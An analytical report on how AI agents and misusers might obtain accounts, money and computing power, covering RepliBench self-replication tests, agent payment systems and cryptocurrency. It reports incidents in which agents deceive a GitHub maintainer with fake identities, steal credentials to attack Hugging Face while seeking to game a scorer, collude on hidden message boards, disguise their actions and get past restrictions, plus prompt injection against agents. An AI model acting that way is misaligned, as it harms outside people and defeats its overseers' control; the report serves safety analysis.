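Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is much better evidence that strangers will do harmful things for money. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95 per cent of these people had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all wanted money. Recruiters used Telegram and TikTok, and often began with a simple, badly paid task before offering more money for a serious one.

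The perpetrators were paid little. About half travelled to the target country for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros. One network of Russian-backed Telegram channels offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, described "almost a pricing menu" in The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026).

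But recruiters needed more than money and a messaging app. Friends brought in some of the younger recruits, and pre-war acquaintances approached many of the Ukrainian refugees. Around 90 per cent of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person. In Lithuania, a network tried twice in September 2024 to burn down a military equipment manufacturer. The second team failed to set the equipment alight, and the organisers sent someone to assess the damage. Such an operation, like RentAHuman, needs intermediaries and a way to check the work.

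Amateurs are also unreliable and easy to catch. European Pravda's *Wagner Group recruiters shift focus to organised sabotage in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities have stopped more attacks than have succeeded. That proportion may be misleading, because investigators can rarely link an attack to Russia unless they identify the attacker. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, most of them by unknown people. But Poland's security service says Russia is now moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May, and Russia would have little reason to do this if it could get good results from cheap strangers.

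Money and messages are therefore enough to get people to commit some physical acts, mostly crude ones such as graffiti and arson. They are less dependable for attacks that require skill, timing or secrecy. Human handlers ran the known cases. An AI agent could approach more people in more languages and keep up each conversation for longer, so the supply of handlers would no longer limit the number of attempts. It would still need a way to pay, and it couldn't easily tell a willing recruit from a police officer posing as one.

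### States and individuals

The organiser's own risk of arrest matters more than the price of a recruit. Suppose, using invented figures, that one attempt in five succeeds and that each attempt carries a one-in-four chance that police will trace and arrest the organiser. An organiser within reach of the police can expect about four attempts before being caught, and less than one success ($0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8$). An intelligence officer in Moscow faces almost no such risk and can keep paying for attempts. Even failed attacks are useful to the officer because they frighten people and use up police time, as Redlowska told The Times (*Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe*, 2026).

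Lack of access constrains individuals far more than states in surveillance too. A federal agency can easily afford a $2 million contract for location data, but almost no stalker can. The main exception is identifying anonymous writers, which a private person can now attempt for a few dollars.

An account ban or a check on drone buyers barely hinders a state that already has the sensors, weapons and recruits. Such a state's limits are more often the law, the officials who have to carry out its orders, and the quality of the models it can get.

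## Can AI agents get accounts, money and computing power for themselves?

A private person who lacks a state's resources might ask an AI agent to get some of them. An agent can come by an account, money or computing power in five ways:

- **Granted:** an operator gives it to the agent, for example by handing over a password or a payment card.
- **Bought:** the agent pays for it, which takes money and usually an account with the seller.
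- **Created:** the agent signs up, as with a free email address, and has to pass whatever checks the provider makes.
- **Stolen:** the agent uses a password or key that belongs to someone else, or breaks into a computer.
- **Persuaded:** the agent talks a person into handing something over or acting on its behalf.

An owner who grants an agent access can limit it or take it back. The other four routes lead to acquired access, and the provider may not know that an agent is involved. One route can also replace another. For example, an agent with a stolen key to a paid service doesn't need money for that service.

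Most of the evidence comes from tests and accidents during tests, in which nobody intended harm. It is still relevant to misuse, because an agent that can open accounts to finish a test could also open them for a scammer.

### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured several of these abilities. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI started from that outcome and worked backwards, dividing it into smaller and smaller abilities until it could test each one. The result was 20 evaluations containing 86 tasks (one passage of AISI's announcement says 65), in four areas:

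| Area | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own trained parameters from a protected computer | Copy a model to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run more copies | Open a cloud account, pass an identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new machines | Make a working copy that can make another copy |
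| Persistence | Keep its access and stay out of human control | Manage a network of machines remotely |

AISI tested seven leading models on the tasks in a sealed environment, with imitations of services such as cloud providers and payment processors. Its main score is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks.

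This is a generous way to score. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the score is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model that scores 50 per cent therefore succeeds in about 7 per cent of single attempts. Whether ten attempts are realistic depends on the barrier. A website may let anyone fill in a sign-up form repeatedly, but a bank that spots a forged passport may block the applicant after the first attempt.

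The models did best with clear, predictable services. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. AISI simulated the email and text-message checks in the task of signing up for Amazon's cloud service, so a good score doesn't show that an agent could get a phone number of its own. This may be a minor limitation, since vendors sell verifications cheaply.

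Every model failed the identity check. The agent had to produce a picture of an invented identity card and a matching photograph that would pass a simple automated check, and many of the cards were crude drawings. AISI concluded that agents would struggle to access the traditional financial system without human help, but it expected scores to rise soon because image generators had just improved. Even a model with a perfect score might not get an account at a bank that checks documents with the issuer.

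Low scores can also reflect reluctance. Some models skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, or reported that they had finished a task without doing anything. RepliBench may therefore underestimate what the same model could do for a misuser who had trained the reluctance out of it. AISI infers that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail outside the test.

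### From 5 to 60 per cent

Scores rose quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models were above 60 per cent on the same 11. These are success rates on part of the benchmark, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier result of 15 evaluations out of 20.

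In the third quarter of 2025 the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, but still had trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. To replicate, a model would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. If, for example, it had a 90 per cent chance of success at each of two early stages and a 30 per cent chance at each of two later ones, it would complete all four about 7 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.07$). AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously.

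The models' weakness at the later stages is less reassuring about misuse, because a scammer or propagandist doesn't need a model that can copy itself from machine to machine. They can start as many copies as they can pay for. They do need accounts, servers and money, and the models already did best at the stages that cover these. Someone with an open-weight model can also skip the first area of RepliBench, since they already have the weights.

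The tests were simplified, and the scores predate more than a year of rapid progress. The best evidence about newer models comes from what they did on the real internet in 2026.

### Fake programmers on GitHub

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in July 2026, when the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to test hacking skills. An agent had to solve a challenge inside the network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see everything the models could do.

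In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This percentage is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would act outside the scope of a test, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and some agents built on what others had left behind.

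In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

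The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

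One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. An account can outlast an agent's run, so the next agent doesn't have to create a new identity. Someone misusing AI who ran many agents could build up a stock of accounts in the same way.

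The agents signed up for accounts, evidently without much difficulty on GitHub, but then failed to get what they wanted by persuasion. It was harder to get a stranger to trust the account, although the maintainer may have objected to the code rather than to the people who seemed to be behind it. AISI warns that in several cases the agents failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a test system and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service and helped remove what the agents had left.

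### Why the agents did it

The test's design partly explains this behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

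At first AISI couldn't tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. The agent's behaviour is therefore hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave if they believed the situation was real. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

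Anthropic had earlier looked for similar behaviour in its own records. It reported four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it real access. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. If the review missed little, such incidents are very rare in ordinary use and testing, but much more common when a difficult hacking task is combined with an open internet connection and disabled filters. Someone trying to misuse an AI could create those conditions on purpose.

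### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A much larger case began at OpenAI earlier in the same month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet, but it gave them access to an internal server that supplied software packages, and the agents found they could leave notes for one another on it.

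Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most of the agents on the message board were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed there.

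Many of the agents already had a way to produce their flags, but they believed the scoring program would also read their records to check how they had got the flags. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort couldn't have improved their scores.

The agents got what they needed mostly by theft, and obtained computing power without paying for it or opening an account. On 10 July, one of them pieced together 14 Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, confirmed that they worked, and shared them. Other agents combined this access with previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and collected more credentials from them. An agent also took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and kept it as a base for later attacks.

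Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public records, reports that the agents also tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHA puzzles so they could open user accounts. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had hijacked users' accounts on the site as early as May. The known break-in relied on other people's accounts, which suggests that these agents found exposed credentials easier to use than the sign-up page.

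The agents also gained from one another. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark text that OpenAI redacted and replaced), sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the group. An agent that persuades others to work for it gains labour and computing power that its operator never granted it, even though the same company pays for all the agents. This doesn't fit neatly into the five routes, where the one persuaded is assumed to be a person.

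OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message on the internal server dates from 12 May, and a team at the company saw some of the activity later that month. But the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't learn of its significance. They blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The attackers first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the activity to the break-in.

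METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, but had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents because there was so much material. It also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The totals are therefore best treated as estimates.

### Notes on other people's websites

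A second group of OpenAI's agents used public websites in a similar way. They were working on ordinary research questions, such as finding a statistic, and OpenAI meant them to read the internet but not to write on it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports about 18,000 posts by agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki in May and June 2026. The agents exchanged answers, impersonated the site's moderators and shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

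The wiki gave the agents a shared memory and a way to communicate, but not a human audience. The site had been edited only 20 times in the previous ten years. The agents also appear to have obtained disposable email addresses, a minor case of creating accounts. The investigators found the agents using internet addresses that belong to cloud companies, but this doesn't show that the agents had rented computers from those companies.

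*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that searched the web for API keys that people had left exposed and used them to download crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, and almost anyone could have got a key by asking for one. The agents may have used stolen keys because it was quicker, or because they had no way to complete the registration.

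Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, trace agents' use of a web security service back to at least 6 March in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The agents sent requests through the service to reach data that they couldn't get directly. Three times in May and June, when ordinary methods failed, they tried to hack the site that held the data. The targets were a university's digital library, a public statistics site and an Australian government health site. A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two more attempts, both crude and unsuccessful, on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national library and archives.

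None of these five attempts seems to have worked, but the public records are incomplete. On the day the first report came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Ali Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had got into staging environments, the test versions of websites that the public isn't meant to see. The investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data, because some of the records had been erased. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the investigators' company counted 55 targeted websites and found attempts to create accounts.

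These cases weaken the argument that agents acquire things only when they are given a hacking task, because the questions were about subjects such as prescriptions, trade and university statistics. The behaviour also occurs in models from more than one company. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists benchmark runs in which models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to stop bots. The investigators didn't establish that any of them succeeded.

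### Earning and spending

In these incidents the agents took what they wanted without paying. An agent that had to pay its own way would need an income that covers its running costs. Suppose it attempts $n$ jobs a day, completes a fraction $p$ of them, earns $v$ for each, and costs $c$ a day to run. It breaks even if

$$n\,p\,v \ge c$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 40 jobs a day, completes a quarter of them and earns $3 per completed job, or $30 a day. If it costs $50 a day to run, it loses $20 a day. A better model that completed half the jobs would earn $60 a day and make a $10 profit. But if customers paid after 30 days, even the better agent would need $1,500 to run until the first payment. To receive the money, it would also have to pass the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench, unless its customers paid in cryptocurrency.

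In 2025, in an early experiment with real money called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic gave the agent its starting money and a way to take payments, and people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers talked it into discounts. The failure came from poor business judgement rather than a lack of access. The result is weak evidence about current models, which handle long tasks much better.

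An agent needs less skill to spend money than to earn it. One agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill on its owner's account. The owner had granted the access, so the agent did not have to pass an identity check or raise money, and the cloud company could bill the owner. A lower spending limit would have stopped the agent sooner. Without a limit, an agent that can use a cloud account can obtain as much computing power as the provider will supply on credit.

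Owners are also granting agents more financial power. AISI examined over 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial tools and sorted them by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new connectors let agents make transactions, such as moving assets or trading, instead of only reading data. AISI didn't check whether the connectors worked as their publishers claimed. A misuser can grant an agent the same kind of access, but only to accounts the misuser already has.

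Running advanced agents on a large scale is expensive. METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. An agent that had to buy that much computing power would need a very profitable business. An agent good at breaking into servers might find it easier to steal computing power than to earn the money for it, but it would still need a model that it could run on those servers. An agent built on Claude or GPT depends on the developer's machines, and stops when the developer closes the account it runs on.

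### Which barriers held

The cases divide by route as follows:

| Route | Case | What stood in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Cloud account that an agent ran up a bill on | The owner's limits on spending | $6,531 spent |
| Granted | Claude's shop | Business judgement | Lost money |
| Bought | Cloud computers in RepliBench | Navigating the provider's website | Often succeeded, in simulation |
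| Created | GitHub identities in AISI's test | Sign-up checks | Succeeded |
| Created | Financial account in RepliBench | Simple identity check | Failed in early 2025 |
| Created | Registration with the Environmental Protection Agency | Bot checks | No known success |
| Stolen | Hugging Face credentials and servers | Secrecy of passwords, secure software | Succeeded |
| Stolen | Keys to FBI crime statistics | Secrecy of the keys | Succeeded |
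| Stolen | Data on university and government sites | Secure software | Mostly failed, as far as is known |
| Persuaded | Simulated donors in RepliBench | Willingness to give | Some success |
| Persuaded | GitHub maintainer | Human review of the code | Failed |

Barriers that depended on every user being careful did worst. Hugging Face has many users, and the agents needed only a few who had left a credential in public. If one user in 10,000 does so, a site with a million users will have about 100 exposed credentials, while a site with 100 users will probably have none. An agent can search for them tirelessly, so the largest services are the most vulnerable, even if their sign-up checks are strict.

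Human review worked in the GitHub case, but each suspicious change takes a reviewer's time. An agent could submit changes to a thousand projects for little more than the cost of running it, and would need only one tired maintainer to accept one. The identity check also worked, but only in a simulation and against models that are now old. None of the results in the table come from testing a current model against a real bank.

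The most dependable barrier, which the table leaves out, was the operator's control over the agents' computing power. In all the incidents at AISI and OpenAI, the agents were running on computing power that their operator had granted. When AISI ended the runs, the activity stopped. On the German wiki, it fell sharply a day after OpenAI seems to have found out. The agents had acquired accounts, messages and other companies' servers, but the operator could still switch them off. This barrier works only if the operator notices the activity and wants to stop it. OpenAI took more than two months from the first message to end the activity, and a misuser running an open-weight model would have no reason to end it.

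### Ability, inclination or permission

An agent may fail to get an account because it can't, because it won't try, or because somebody has blocked it. In RepliBench, agents failed identity checks because they couldn't pass them, though reluctance also lowered some scores. By mid-2026, agents could get free accounts with light checks and get into systems that had a careless user, so they were limited mainly by whether they were willing and allowed to do so.

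Rules about what an agent may do had little effect on many of the agents at OpenAI. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the use of a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face until a message on the board gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. A technical restriction, such as a sealed network, can stop an agent whatever it has concluded about the rules, but the agents found holes in OpenAI's restrictions.

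It is harder to judge how inclined agents are to misbehave, because only a minority did. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 1,200 used the message board. Most had tasks that no model had solved, and OpenAI thinks its training had rewarded some kinds of cheating. If that is right, better training and solvable tasks should make such behaviour rarer. Companies that deploy agents have a strong interest in reducing it, since they pay the agents' bills and are liable for what the agents do.

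A misuser can ask an agent for 1,000 accounts, so the agent doesn't have to think of the idea itself. Success then depends on whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, whether it can do the job. A commercial model with its safeguards on may refuse, and its developer may notice the request. Nobody can count on either with an open-weight model, whose users can train away its refusals. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

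Light sign-up checks and exposed passwords would then offer little protection against someone misusing such a model. Accounts that require a verified identity would still be harder to get, as would a reputation that leads strangers to trust the account.

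## What changes when businesses open accounts and payments to AI agents?

Many companies now deliberately help agents get past sign-up pages and payment forms. An agent that can't open an account or pay for anything is of limited use to an honest customer, who has to do those steps by hand. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, describe the usual sign-up process as a wall built for humans. They warn that an agent stuck behind it may take its work to another provider, which would lose Cloudflare a customer.

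### One purchase, step by step

Payment systems currently assume that a human is clicking "buy", according to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google designed AP2 for purchases made by AI agents. For example, a music fan might ask an agent to buy two concert tickets, for no more than $150 in total, when they go on sale at three in the morning. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in, and has added support for purchases with no human present. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 works with Verifiable Intent, a system that Mastercard developed with Google to prove what a user approved.

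The fan first approves two mandates, which are digitally signed files that state what the agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods (two tickets to this concert) and a Payment Mandate covers the money (at most $150, from this card). Both are "open" at first because nobody knows the exact price yet. The fan signs with a cryptographic key, often one stored on their phone, and any later change to the limit would invalidate the signature.

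The agent also needs a payment credential, which doesn't have to be the card number. In the protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the merchant's payment company issues a one-time token. OpenAI sets the token's maximum amount and expiry date based on what the user chose to buy, as its *Key concepts* explains. Someone who stole the token could spend no more than that amount, and only until the token expired.

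When the sale opens, the agent visits the ticket seller's website, where it looks much like a ticket tout's bot. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are meant to help merchants tell the two apart. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) explains that both use Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests to the website with a private key, and the merchant or a company such as Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key the agent registered. This check works whether the agent pays by card or in cryptocurrency, according to Cloudflare (2025). A valid signature shows which agent is visiting, but a tout could also use a registered agent.

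If the tickets cost $70 each, the mandates become "closed" and record the exact order and the total of $140. The payment request then goes to the fan's bank, which can still refuse it. A signed record shows what the fan allowed and what the agent bought, and Verifiable Intent can limit each company's view to the part it needs. If the agent had bought four tickets, the record would show the mistake, and the fan could dispute the charge. Mastercard argues that agents will rely on cards partly because cards come with identity checks and dispute rights, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce*.

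### Where a human is identified

In the card schemes, a bank identified the human when it opened the customer's account, long before the agent started shopping, and the agent shops under that identity.

x402 can work without any such check. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that programmers had hardly used. An agent asks a website for something, such as a set of data, and the website replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and a company known as a facilitator checks the payment and posts it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Agents usually pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, points out that no human approves the payment, which leaves no place for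 a confirmation step or a review.

Cloudflare is building wallets that let an account's owner give each agent an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment (Papper, *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*). The owner can fund the wallet with a bank transfer that Cloudflare converts into stablecoins, and can either give the agents an identity or stay pseudonymous, as Fortune (2026) reported. With a bank transfer, the bank would know who the owner is even if the seller didn't. But Papper also expects some owners to pay in stablecoins they already have, which wouldn't have to involve a bank. Most of these functions were not yet available in August, according to Search Engine Journal.

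| Scheme | Where a human is identified | Who can stop or reverse a payment |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 with a card | At the bank, and through the key that signs the mandates | The bank, the card network, the payment company |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | At the bank; the merchant also checks the agent's key | The same companies |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | At the bank; the user also chooses the item on screen | The same companies |
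| Cloudflare Wallets | At the bank, if the owner pays by transfer | The owner can set limits in advance |
| x402 with stablecoins | Possibly nowhere, otherwise where the owner bought the coins | The coin's issuer can freeze money but can't easily return it |

The payment method matters more than the protocol. AP2 also supports stablecoins, and Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a version of x402 without a blockchain, in which the website charges the account linked to the agent's signature.

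### How much agents buy

Agents still account for very little spending. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that "it all remains very small" (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). Visa processed 281 billion transactions that year and didn't disclose how many came from agents. In July Mastercard cited research that put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4 per cent by number and 0.2 per cent by value. If that is right, the average agent purchase is worth about half the average online purchase.

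Some early products failed. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. By March 2026, it was reportedly closing the service because of poor results. Forrester found that most merchants with ChatGPT apps seemed to send customers to their own websites to pay, so a person still completes the purchase.

Most of the activity behind the far more impressive headline figures for x402 has nothing to do with AI. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 18.3 million x402 payments in August, worth $2.59 billion. About 88 per cent of the money went through one program that moves coins from one blockchain to another. Two repetitive loops made up 83 per cent of the payments that looked like agents' work. In one, a wallet had paid the same address about 0.7 cents roughly three times a second for 52 days.

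Hodge counted only payments that known x402 facilitators had handled and found about $52.7 million since May 2025. Removing payments that looked suspicious, such as those from addresses that paid themselves, left $25.62 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The range is wide because an AI agent and a simple script leave the same record on a blockchain. Hodge looked for payers that paid varying prices, which would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing.

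With so little money involved, the absence of a wave of fraud through these systems tells us almost nothing about how safe they are.

### Accounts on request

Agents can also open accounts with some web companies. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) and Stripe introduced a system that lets an agent create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a web address and publish a website there. The user only has to sign in to Stripe and accept Cloudflare's terms. The agent picks a service from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, Cloudflare opens the account and gives the agent a key to it, and Stripe supplies a payment token so that the agent never handles the card number. Stripe offers services from other companies in the same way, including HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos.

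By default an agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider. With that limit, the agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill would have stopped at $100.

An agent that buys something through Stripe may leave a better trail than ordinary sign-up does, because it brings a customer with a means of payment, while many web companies ask a new user for little more than an email address. But Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to play Stripe's role. If one of those platforms checks its users poorly, Cloudflare will be relying on that check, and people planning misuse will look for the most careless platform.

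Cloudflare went further on 19 June, when *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (Chatterjee et al., 2026) announced that agents could publish software without signing up. Cloudflare deletes the software after 60 minutes unless a person signs in and takes over the account. Until then, nobody has to identify themselves. An hour is far too short to build up readers for a fake news site, but a scam page may need only a few minutes if its victims are already on the phone. Free web hosting was already easy to get, so the change probably saves a misuser time more than it gives them anything new.

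### Agents with cryptocurrency

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency makes agents dangerous in ways that bank accounts don't. A bank can refuse a payment, freeze an account or tell the police who owns it. Marino and Juels identify four properties of blockchains that leave no one able to do these things.

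Cryptocurrency payments are "sovereign", meaning that no bank or government stands between the payer and the recipient, so nobody can hold up the payment. Blockchains are also immutable, so nobody can reverse a payment. Smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out, are immutable too, and even their creators can't change them. Users are pseudonymous, because opening an address takes only a pair of cryptographic keys, and an agent can generate as many pairs as it likes without showing anyone a document. Smart contracts also make trade "trustless", because they can release the money automatically once the goods arrive, so strangers can deal with each other without a court or a middleman.

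In one of their scenarios, somebody tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The police might discover the scheme but be unable to shut it down. If the agent itself ran on a decentralised network, they might be unable to stop it either. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because the operator's control over computing power was the most dependable barrier in the incidents at AISI and OpenAI. But an agent that depends on a commercial model would still stop when the model's developer cut it off.

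Trustless payment might also help a misuser hire accomplices, who currently can't go to court if the misuser doesn't pay them. It works best for digital goods, because a program can check that a file has arrived much more easily than that somebody has collected a parcel.

Agents have already made money with cryptocurrency. One agent received a wallet containing a joke currency called GOAT and began promoting it, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. The agent's unusual story helped attract buyers, so this may be hard for other agents to repeat.

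The four properties fit Bitcoin much better than the coins agents use. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the money paid through x402 was in a single stablecoin, USDC. Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving it. Agents' payments therefore depend on a choke point at least as narrow as the card networks. Blocking an address is slower than refusing a payment, however, because somebody has to report the address first, and by then an agent may have moved the money.

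Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges, cash machines and companies that store customers' keys can check identities and stop suspicious payments, but object that some exchanges barely check and that an agent could learn to prefer those. They also propose new points of control, such as a kill switch in smart contracts, which would restore someone's power to intervene.

Public ledgers also help investigators. Anyone can read them, so Bitquery could count millions of strangers' payments, which nobody outside Visa can do with Visa's records. But a ledger doesn't necessarily show who made a payment. Bitquery found that 20 wallets relayed nine in ten x402 payments on one blockchain and that all 20 got their money from the same source, but it couldn't work out who owned them. Hodge adds that agents make huge numbers of tiny payments, so checks designed for people are likely to miss them.

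### Hijacked agents

A misuser can avoid all these checks by taking over an agent that has already passed them. OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025, runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and is most useful when it can reach the owner's email, calendar, files and chat apps. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that some owners had accidentally put the program's control page on the public internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found that anyone who reached such a page could read the agent's whole configuration file, including every password and key it used. A quick search turned up hundreds of these exposed pages.

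O'Reilly warned that an intruder could write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, join ongoing conversations and copy private files. The activity would look normal because it would come through connections the owner had set up. The intruder could also change what the agent showed the owner, for example by hiding a warning from the bank.

Even without a password or an exposed control page, an attacker can hide instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads, and the agent may obey them. This is called prompt injection. In January an attacker put an instruction in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI system that sorted the reports was vulnerable to this, and the attacker used further flaws to get a malicious package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

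In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents with their own accounts would deal with strangers. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information or were fooled by false identities, and one system was partly taken over.

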